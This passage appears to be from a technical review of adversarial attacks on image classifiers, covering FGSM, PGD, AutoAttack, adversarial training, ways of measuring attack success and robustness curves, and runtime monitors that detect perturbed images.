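The one-step least-likely-class attack was weaker at 16 than at 8, as we would expect if it overshot. Its iterative version left almost no correct answers at 16, so nearly all the images that withstood the other attacks had an adversarial example within that limit. The basic iterative method also missed many of these examples, so its plateau at about 26% reflects the attack's weakness.

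A larger ε still helps an attacker who has to work with a substitute network. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples on one Inception v3 network and tested the successful ones on a second, trained from a different random start. When ε rose from 8 to 16, the number that fooled the first network grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the second grew by more than 20%. At ε = 16, 56% of the successful FGSM images also fooled the second network, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. The least-likely-class attack transferred worst even though it was the strongest against the first network, possibly because iterative attacks adapt too closely to one network's parameters.

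### One step and twenty steps on eight datasets

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested eight ResNet-50 networks on several kinds of photographs. One network had learned from labelled ImageNet pictures and the other seven from the same pictures without labels. For datasets other than ImageNet, they kept each network fixed and trained only a new final layer.

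Their *Supplementary Material* reports FGSM and 20-step PGD at perturbation sizes of 0.25 and 1. These must be grey levels, because a change of a quarter of the full pixel range would reduce accuracy far more. The table gives the percentage accuracy of MoCoV3, the network with the highest average accuracy under attack on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean | FGSM, 0.25 | PGD, 0.25 | FGSM, 1 | PGD, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
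| ImageNet | 74.6 | 42.7 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 92.9 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 17.2 |
| Flowers | 94.1 | 64.5 | 63.3 | 25.0 | 1.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 75.4 | 51.7 | 51.2 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Aircraft | 58.8 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Cars | 63.6 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 33.0 | 35.2 | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 19.3 | 18.4 | 28.8 | 0.0 |

FGSM and PGD were nearly equally effective at a quarter of a grey level, as expected where the network is close to linear, but they differed by up to 52 points at one grey level. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FGSM also became weaker against seven of the eight networks when ε quadrupled. PGD left MoCoV3 with no correct answers on CIFAR-10, although a reader who saw only the FGSM results might conclude that MoCoV3 is more robust to large perturbations than to small ones.

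More steps made little difference. With 40 instead of 20, PGD lowered MoCoV3's ImageNet accuracy at one grey level from 1.06% to 0.82%.

### Minimum-norm attacks

FGSM and PGD search for an error within a given ε, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes one. This gives an estimate of each image's threshold, so a single run per image is enough to estimate the whole robustness-perturbation curve.

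DeepFool, from 2016, starts from the linear case. If a linear classifier has weights w and gives an image the score s, the shortest path to the boundary in the L2 norm has length |s|/‖w‖₂ and runs parallel to w. A neural network is only approximately linear, so DeepFool repeats the calculation:

1. For every rival class k, it computes the difference between the top logit and the rival's logit, fₖ = Z_top − Zₖ, and the gradient of that difference.
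2. It estimates the distance to each boundary as fₖ/‖∇fₖ‖₂ and picks the nearest.
3. It moves the image by that distance towards the boundary and starts again, until the label changes.

The Carlini and Wagner attack has the same goal and uses a general-purpose optimiser. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies as long as the model still classifies the image correctly.

An accuracy figure for such an attack means little without the size of the changes to the images. Podder and Ghosh rank DeepFool as the most effective of six attacks because it reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to 1%, while FGSM reduced it to 10%. But they also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality from which one can calculate the typical change to a pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, that change is about 0.07 for FGSM and 0.74 for DeepFool. A change of 0.74 obliterates the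 digit, so DeepFool had evidently failed to find a small perturbation. The basic iterative method is fairer to compare with FGSM because it changed the pixels about as much. It reduced accuracy to 2%.

### AutoAttack

PGD needs a step length, a number of steps and a loss function, and a bad choice can make a fragile network look robust. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to take these choices out of the tester's hands. It runs four attacks in sequence:

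1. APGD-CE is a form of PGD that raises the cross-entropy and adjusts its own step length.
2. APGD-DLR does the same with another loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims at particular wrong classes.
3. FAB is a minimum-norm attack that, like DeepFool, treats the boundary as locally flat.
4. Square changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's outputs but no gradient.

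The second loss guards against a weakness of cross-entropy. If a network's logits are very far apart, the probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1, and the gradient becomes so small that rounding errors can distort it. The basic form of the new loss divides the gap between the correct logit and its best rival by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = −(Z_y − max Zᵢ over i ≠ y) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎).

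Multiplying every logit by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. Square instead covers defences that make the gradient useless without moving the boundary.

AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the images that withstood the previous ones, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The benchmark *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack to compare published networks, and cites a large study in which AutoAttack produced stronger evaluations than almost all of the original papers. The organisers of *RobustBench* still ask for attacks designed against individual defences, because developers may learn to build networks that resist these four attacks in particular.

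Some researchers shorten the test to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and Square on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and estimates that its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard.

### Training on one-step attacks

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training images and recomputes them as the network changes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet with the one-step least-likely-class attack. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions. They chose the perturbation size ε at random for each image, up to 16 grey levels, because networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only to that ε.

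The adversarially trained network classified 77.6% of clean images correctly. Under the attack used in training, with ε from 2 to 16, its accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 74.5%. Under the iterative version of that attack, its accuracy fell to 29.1% at ε = 2 and 1.5% at ε = 16, compared with 23.3% and 0.7% for an ordinary network. Against the basic iterative method, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

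Networks trained on FGSM produced a stranger result. They were more accurate under attack than without it:

| Attack in training and test | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely class, one step | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took many steps. They therefore advise against testing robustness with the original FGSM and recommend replacing the correct label with the network's own prediction.

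*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this account because it observed the effect even when the attack had no access to the correct labels. It compared the loss gradients at clean and altered images and found a slightly negative correlation for some perturbation sizes, in which case the FGSM direction lowers the loss instead of raising it. On this view, training on one-step attacks shapes the network's loss surface so that the attack steps in the wrong direction, even without leaked labels. Under either explanation, high accuracy under FGSM is little evidence that such a network resists other attacks.

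### Training on iterative attacks

Kurakin and colleagues also tried to train on iterative examples but saw no benefit, and suspected that they needed much larger networks. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues made PGD training the standard method. It looks for parameters that keep the loss low under the worst permitted perturbation:

minimise over θ the average of  max J(θ, x + δ, y),  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

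PGD approximates the inner maximum for every training image, and an ordinary training step then adjusts θ. With ten PGD steps, each training step needs ten extra forward and backward passes.

Such training moves the robustness-perturbation curve to the right. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for networks of a small design, PreactResNet-18, trained with ten-step PGD:

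| Dataset | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

On CIFAR-10, about half the images withstood the attack at 8 grey levels, whereas PGD defeated MoCoV3 on almost two-thirds of images at a quarter of a grey level. The first perturbation is more than thirty times as large, though the comparison is rough because the designs and attacks differ. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still falls as the perturbation grows, and at 32 grey levels it is close to the 10% that guessing would achieve.

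One-step training can come close to these results if it adds random noise to the image before the step, as N-FGSM does. On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM reached 22.68% at 8/255 and 10.30% at 16/255, but fell to zero at 32/255. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network resists the one-step attack used in training but loses its resistance to iterative attacks. The ImageNet networks of 2016 had shown the same pattern. A one-step method modified to prevent the collapse kept 3.46% at 32/255.

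### The best networks so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboards. The table shows the most robust network for each test. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, gives the attack success rate among images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
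|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% |

All four use MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values after training. Their robust accuracy is far above the average entry's, which is 53% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 47% on ImageNet. The leaderboards include no networks from after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a different network first on CIFAR-10, but with the same underlying design, WideResNet-94-16.

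The ImageNet limit is half the CIFAR limit, so the similar success rates of 20% and 21% don't mean the two networks are equally robust. The 62.12% also reflects ordinary mistakes. The network mislabels 21 of every 100 ImageNet pictures without an attack and another 17 under attack.

Training a network to resist attacks lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The one-step training that Kurakin and colleagues used in 2016 lowered clean accuracy by less than one point but gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 91.0% on clean images, and the most robust network makes more than twice as many errors on them.

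## How attack success is measured

The attack success rates for the leading RobustBench networks, from 9% to 40%, include only images that a network labels correctly without an attack. Other papers divide by all test images, and some also count images that the network already mislabeled as successes. The same experiment can therefore have different success rates depending on which images are counted.

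### One experiment, several rates

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack at a fixed ε makes it mislabel 400 of those 950, and the other 50 images remain mislabeled.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |
| Error under attack, all images | (50 + 400) / 1,000 | 45% |
| Success rate, initially correct images | 400 / 950 | 42.1% |
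| Errors caused by the attack, all images | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |

For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) and *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) divide by the number of images classified correctly before the attack, so both would report 42.1%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by all images and would report 45%. The last row is the adversarial error that Cubuk and colleagues fitted with power laws.

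Some papers count every image whose predicted label changes, even if the original prediction was wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) calls the share of such images the margin loss. If the attack also moved 30 of the 50 misclassified images to a different wrong label, the margin loss would be 43%. Computing it doesn't require the correct labels, so it also works on unlabelled images.

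A reader who knows the clean accuracy can convert the success rate among initially correct images into robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate, which here is 0.95 × 0.579 = 0.55. A success rate reported without clean accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a second classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and loses 300 of them under attack. Its success rate of 37.5% looks better than the first classifier's 42.1%, but its robust accuracy is only 50%. Clean accuracy can differ by much more than in this example. It ranged from 49.0% to 78.0% among the ImageNet models that Dong and colleagues compared.

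These figures come from a sample of images. At a robust accuracy of 55% on 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. With 10,000 images, it extends about 1 point. Comparing two classifiers on the same images is more precise, because only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. If, out of 1,000 images, only the first classifier withstands the attack on 40 and only the second does on 20, the difference in robust accuracy is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 points either way.

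The confidence interval doesn't allow for a weak attack, and testing more images doesn't correct for one.

### Targeted and untargeted success

For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues pick each image's target at random from the wrong classes and divide the number of successes by the total number of images. If the classifier gives 150 of the 1,000 images their target label, the targeted success rate is 15%. The same classifier can still have an untargeted rate of 42.1% at the same ε.

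In theory, an untargeted attack is always at least as easy as a targeted one, since producing the target wrong label also counts as an untargeted success. This doesn't always hold for real algorithms. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower the confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise the confidence in another class. An attacker who aims at each wrong class in turn may therefore find errors that a single untargeted run misses. Scionis and colleagues test this way, aiming separate runs at the nine most probable wrong classes and accepting any wrong label that results.

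### The worst case for each image

A test usually includes several attacks, and the reported success rate depends on whether the tester combines their results image by image or only compares their overall rates. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on the first 500 of 1,000 images and attack B fools it on the other 500. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, so reporting the higher rate gives 50%, but an attacker who tries both on every image succeeds on all 1,000.

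Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the correct procedure attack bundling. For each image, the tester checks whether any attack succeeded, and only then averages over the images:

worst-case error = mean over images of (max over attacks of the error on that image).

The bundled error rate counts an image as an error if any of the attacks succeeds on it. It is at least as high as the highest error rate of a single attack, and it can be far higher. For example, if each of n attacks succeeds on just one of n images, and no two succeed on the same image, every attack has an error rate of 1/n while the bundled rate is 100%.

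Goodfellow also criticises tables that present results from many attacks as evidence for a defence. In his invented example, a classifier has error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. It appears to do well against two of them, but an attacker would choose the third.

With strong attacks, the gap between the worst case for each image and the single worst attack is usually modest. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst case for each image, but note that the two results are often very close. When *RobustBench* listed its leading CIFAR-10 network in 2021, a further attack lowered the robust accuracy found by AutoAttack only from 66.58% to 66.56%. In Goodfellow's own MNIST test, combining a short PGD run, a long one and random noise was only slightly stronger than the long run alone. Combining several random restarts of PGD made a bigger difference.

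Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks on an image and keep the best result. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can do this in private, so banning suspicious accounts doesn't prevent it. But an attacker who sees the image only moments before the attack may not have time for several attempts. If the classifier's output is partly random, the attacker has to test each perturbed image repeatedly and choose the one that works best on average.

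### The curve and its summaries

Robust accuracy at one ε is a single point on the robustness-perturbation curve. A minimum-norm attack yields the whole curve from one run per image. Dong and colleagues obtain the curve from fixed-ε attacks by running a binary search on each image for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. They try an ε, then a smaller one if the attack succeeded or a larger one if it failed, halving the interval each time. Five runs narrow a range of 0 to 32 grey levels to an interval of one grey level. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses the same procedure.

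The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one ε also succeeds at every larger ε. FGSM can violate this assumption by overshooting, and the search may then return a threshold that is too high.

Dong and colleagues plot a second curve, which shows accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. A classifier whose accuracy reaches zero after 100 steps is harder to attack than one whose accuracy reaches zero after 10, even though both have a robust accuracy of zero.

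The median smallest perturbation, which is the ε at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, summarizes a curve in one number. Another summary is the area under the curve, which equals the mean smallest perturbation if the curve extends to the point where accuracy reaches zero. If the smallest perturbations for five images are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 28 grey levels, the median is 4 but the mean is 8, because one unusually robust image accounts for most of the area.

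The area also depends on clean accuracy, since an image that the model misclassifies before any attack adds nothing to it. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the area can't be used to fairly compare models whose clean accuracies differ. This objection matters when isolating the effect of an attack, but someone who cares about all errors may want to count the clean ones too.

A large area can also come from perturbations at which the classifier is already useless. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, describe an earlier measure that subtracts the accuracy of random guessing. They propose a stricter one, which counts the area only up to the point where accuracy falls below a usable level τ:

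EVP(τ) = ∫ a(ε) dε, from 0 to the smallest ε at which a(ε) < τ,

where a(ε) is the accuracy at perturbation size ε. As an illustration they describe software that reads handwriting for a postal service, where an error rate above 5% would cost more than the software saves.

McCoppin and colleagues applied the measure to ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different L2 limits. With τ at 70%, the network trained at a limit of 0.5 scored higher than those trained at larger limits. The networks trained at larger limits withstood large perturbations better, but mostly where their accuracy was already below 70%, and they were less accurate at small perturbations.

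### Rankings that change with ε

Two classifiers' curves can cross, so that one is more robust to small perturbations and the other to large ones. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, examined how often papers would miss such a crossing. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at a single ε, five used a few values, and five examined the range extensively. Three of the last five studied randomised smoothing, a defence that yields, as a by-product, a perturbation size for each image up to which the classification is guaranteed not to change.

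The table gives the error rate under PGD, on the full CIFAR-10 test set, for published networks trained in five ways. The networks all have the same small design.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Wide margins in two norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

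Adversarial training had the lowest error at 1/255 and the highest of the four defences at 8/255. The one-point gap between 91% and 92% is close to the sampling error, but the 19-point gap to the robust loss is much larger. These networks have only two convolutional layers and are far less robust than the best current models, so the table shows that reversals occur, but not how common they are among strong defences.

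Risse and colleagues also prove that there is no general limit on the number of such reversals. For any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no value in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error at every size on one list and the second has the lower error at every size on the other. An author could therefore make either classifier look better by choosing ε.

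More recently, Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences at ten perturbation sizes. As the perturbation size changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five ranks under the L2 norm, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under the L∞ norm.

Under AutoAttack at the usual L2 limit of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained under the L∞ norm had a robust accuracy of 71.1%, while another trained against three norms at once had 58.9%. Despite this 12-point deficit, the second network had the higher robust accuracy at larger perturbations.

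These numbers probably overstate the instability a leaderboard user would face. Many of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences were not designed for the L2 norm, and the curves of a mixed group are likely to cross more often. Each test used 1,000 images, so sampling error alone can reorder networks with similar accuracies. Under the L∞ norm, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair whose curves crossed above the standard ε. Most of the other changes in rank must therefore come from smaller perturbations, where differences in clean accuracy still strongly influence the ranking.

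### Ranking by frontiers

Scionis and colleagues propose a ranking that doesn't require choosing ε. They run a pool of minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image, which applies attack bundling to distances. The resulting curve, the attack frontier, is the lowest estimate of robust accuracy that the pool can provide.

An attack optimality index then measures how close a single attack, or a cheaper group of attacks, comes to the frontier:

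index = (c·E − area under the attack's curve) / (c·E − area under the frontier),

where c is the clean accuracy and E the ε at which the frontier reaches zero. The product c·E is the area that would remain if no attack worked. For example, let c be 0.95 and E be 0.1, so that c·E is 0.095. If the areas are 0.041 for the attack and 0.035 for the frontier, the index is 0.054/0.060, or 90%.

Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they build smaller groups step by step. Each step gives more queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to the attack that raises the index most per query. They chose the groups using 17 defences and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries, the groups matched or exceeded AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13 under the L2 norm and on 10 under the L∞ norm. But AutoAttack was on average 0.2 points stronger at the standard L∞ limits, so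 the new method's advantage is mainly at other points on the curve.

The Defense Optimality Index applies the same idea in reverse to rank defences. It compares each defence with an imaginary classifier whose threshold on each image is the largest that any defence achieved. The index is the area under the defence's curve divided by the area under the imaginary classifier's curve, called the defence frontier. These areas are mean thresholds, so an index of 60% means that the defence's average threshold is 60% of the imaginary classifier's.

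When defences have similar robust accuracy at a fixed ε, the index can reverse their order. On CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm, the defence with the highest index, 87.7%, had a robust accuracy of 66.5% at ε = 8/255, while two others had 67.8%. The index does not require choosing an ε, but its ranking still depends on the norm. The same defence fell into the bottom half under each of the other three norms tested.

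The index also depends on the pool, because a new defence that sets a record on some images raises the frontier and lowers the index of every other defence. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so they can't fairly test a defence that makes gradients useless. The area also doesn't show where on the curve a defence is strong. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge all three limits and advise users to consider which perturbation sizes matter for their purpose.

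### Checks on the attack

Every measure so far depends on the attack working properly, and the curve helps reveal when it doesn't. Carlini and colleagues list checks for this, including the following.

| What should happen | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|
| Success doesn't fall as ε grows | The attack is flawed, for example because it overshoots |
| An attack without a limit succeeds on every image | The tester has applied the attack incorrectly |
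| Many small steps work better than one large step | The many-step attack contains a mistake or its steps are too long |
| White-box attacks work better than black-box attacks | The defence hides or distorts the gradient |
| Doubling the number of steps doesn't raise success | The attack stopped too early |
| Random search finds no errors that the other attacks missed | The other attacks need improvement |

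If the measured success rate falls as the perturbation limit ε grows, the tester can reuse each successful adversarial image from the smaller limit at the larger one, where it is still allowed. The rate then no longer falls, but a better attack might also succeed on the images where this one failed.

An attack with no limit on perturbation size can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so an error must exist for every image. If the attack's success rate levels off at 80%, it has missed existing errors on a fifth of the images, and its failures at small ε are also weak evidence of robustness. Once an attack reaches 100%, its success rate is uninformative, and Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median perturbation size instead.

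Some reported results can be ruled out without inspecting the attack. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives this grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

The same reasoning applies to any two images from different classes. If no pixel value differs by more than d, an attacker with a limit of d/2 can turn both into the same intermediate image, and the classifier must be wrong about one of them. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest d between images of different classes in several datasets, using up to 10,000 images for most of them. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. For the closest pair of traffic signs, the attacker needs a limit of about 9/255, just above the common limit of 8/255.

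Faulty software can also produce misleading results. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks. On CIFAR-10, the automatic version of PGD used in AutoAttack had an optimality of 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute differences like this to details such as the number of restarts or the loss function, so an attack's name alone does not establish its strength.

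Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence may pass every check on their list and still be ineffective. Some of the strongest defences known in 2019 didn't satisfy all of the checks.

### Why benchmarks still agree on one ε

An agreed ε makes results comparable. *RobustBench* had collected more than 120 evaluations by 2021, and its organisers rerun the standard test instead of relying on the developers' figures. They use limits established in the literature, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which are small enough that the correct label should stay the same. A fixed value also prevents developers from choosing the ε that makes their own method look best, a danger that Risse and colleagues' theorem shows.

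The agreed value is usually the limit that developers trained their networks to withstand. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limits claimed for that defence. If developers claim that a network is robust up to 8/255, a successful attack at 16/255 doesn't disprove the claim, though users may still want to know about it.

The drawback is that developers can tune a network to the tested ε. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks, one trained on MNIST and one on pictures of clothing, changed slope near the ε used in training. They think this may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that training pushed the thresholds just past the tested value without making the networks much more robust to larger perturbations.

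The computing required used to be a strong argument for measuring success at a single ε, and both Risse and colleagues and McCoppin and colleagues concede that curves take much more of it. Minimum-norm attacks have weakened that argument. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries for one ε, while their groups of attacks estimated a whole curve with 4,000 to 12,000. Leaderboards can also cover a range by testing at many fixed values. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests each defence against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each.

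## What a monitor measures and when it has failed

Attack success rates describe only the classifier. Whether an attack also gets past a monitor depends on the signal the monitor uses. Ferreira and colleagues group monitors that run outside the classifier according to the signal they use.

### The image

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. If engineers train it only on ordinary images, it tends to rebuild unusual ones badly. A monitor can therefore use the reconstruction error as its score:

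s(x) = ‖x − R(x)‖₂², where R(x) is the rebuilt image.

FGSM changes nearly all n pixel values by ε. If the autoencoder produces the same output as it would without the attack, and the perturbation is unrelated to the usual reconstruction error, the score rises by about nε². For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the rise is 0.19 at 2/255 and 3.0 at 8/255. The rise at 2/255 may be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between clean images.

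Other monitors examine frequency content, as in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021). A Fourier transform splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, and a simple monitor can score the image by the share of its energy in the fine patterns. Photographs have most of their energy in coarse patterns. An attack often raises one pixel's value and lowers its neighbour's, which adds energy to the fine patterns, so it is likely to increase the score.

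A monitor that measures cruder properties can miss the perturbation. One monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. An attack that raises about as many pixel values as it lowers leaves the average brightness almost unchanged, so only the other three properties could reveal it.

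None of these scores depends on the classifier, so an attack on the classifier alone doesn't systematically lower them. For the same reason, they can't show whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

### The classifier's features

A classifier's last layer computes the logits from a list of numbers called features, e(x). Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the Mahalanobis distance as a common way to compare these features with those of the training images:

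d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that differs from the class average by 4 in the first feature has a distance of 16/4 = 4. An image that differs by only 1.5 in the second has a distance of 2.25/0.25 = 9, because that feature rarely varies so much. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tests a simpler rule, which measures the ordinary distance to the nearest training images in feature space.

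An attack must change the features to change the label, but it may move the score either way. The distance grows if the new features lie between two classes or far outside all of them, but stays small if they lie among the training features of the wrong class, because the formula takes the minimum over all classes.

Features also leave out whatever the classifier didn't need to learn. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats' features, and the Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance at separating the dogs from familiar images.

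### The output

The simplest output monitor raises an alarm when the largest softmax probability is low. An energy monitor instead uses log Σ exp(Zᵢ), where Zᵢ is the logit for class i. This value is high when at least one logit is high. The table applies both monitors to a picture of a pedestrian, with invented logits for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "lamp post".

| Image | Logits | Label | Largest probability | log Σ exp(Zᵢ) |
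|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4, 2, 1 | Pedestrian | 0.84 | 4.17 |
| Attack stops just past the boundary | 3, 3.1, 1 | Cyclist | 0.49 | 3.81 |
| Attack continues | 2, 7, 1 | Cyclist | 0.99 | 7.01 |

A minimum-norm attack typically stops just past the boundary, where both values are lower than for the clean image. FGSM and PGD use a fixed ε and often push the image so far past the boundary that the wrong answer appears more trustworthy than the original correct one. The maxout networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked made confident errors of this kind.

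Output monitors can't flag an unusual image that produces confident logits, which *CORE* (2026) calls a "fundamental blind spot". *ViM* (2022) points out that some of the information in the features can't be recovered from the logits, because the last layer discards it. In a network with 512 features and ten classes, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. An attack has to change the features in other directions to alter the logits, but it may also change them in the directions that don't affect the logits. A feature monitor can then flag the image even though the output looks normal.

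### Agreement between frames, sensors or tasks

A monitor can also compare several answers about the same scene. For video, its score could be the number of times an object's label changes in the last ten frames. An attack on a single frame changes the label twice, once when the error appears and once when it ends. If the attack produces the same wrong label in every frame, the score stays at zero.

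If a monitor has a second sensor, its score can be the difference between the distance to an obstacle estimated from the camera and the distance measured by a laser scanner. An attack on the camera image can change only the camera estimate, so a large error in that estimate raises the score. Ferreira and colleagues note that such checks suit tasks with a geometric component. A laser scanner can confirm that a road sign is 20 metres away, but not that the classifier has read it correctly.

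Two tasks can check each other in a similar way. If one network labels each pixel and another estimates depth, the score could be the share of "road" pixels whose estimated depth doesn't fit a flat surface. An attack on the labels is likely to raise this score if the depth estimate stays accurate. If the two networks share most of their layers, the attack may distort the depth estimate too, which makes the effect on the score harder to predict.

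### Thresholds and error rates

A score becomes an alarm only once someone chooses a threshold. Suppose a monitor gives higher scores to more suspicious images, and a small test produces these results:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Ten clean | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 14 |
| Five attacked | 5.5, 8.5, 10, 12, 15 |

If the monitor raises an alarm at every score above 9, it flags one of the ten clean images, so the false alarm rate is 10%. It misses two of the five attacked images, so the miss rate is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 7 reduces the miss rate to 20% but raises the false alarm rate to 30%.

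The AUROC summarises the monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the share of all attacked-clean image pairs in which the attacked image has the higher score. Here that happens in 41 of 50 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.82.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a usable threshold. If another monitor gave four of the attacked images a score of 8.5 and the fifth a score of 9.5, its AUROC would also be 0.82. But with the alarm threshold at 9, it would detect one attacked image instead of three. Many papers therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, often 5%.

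Even a 5% false alarm rate may be too high in practice. With a camera that takes ten images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one image in 1,000 is attacked, and the monitor detects 60% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 10%. Out of 100,000 images, it would raise 60 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

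### Missing a threat or missing an error

A miss rate depends on what the monitor is supposed to find. Under threat detection, a monitor fails when it raises no alarm at an attacked or otherwise unusual image. Under error detection, it fails when it raises no alarm at an image the classifier has mislabelled. The table shows when a silent monitor has failed under each definition.

| Image | Classifier | Threat detection | Error detection |
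|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right | Correct | Correct |
| Clean | Wrong | Correct | Miss |
| Attacked | Right | Miss | Correct |
| Attacked | Wrong | Miss | Miss |

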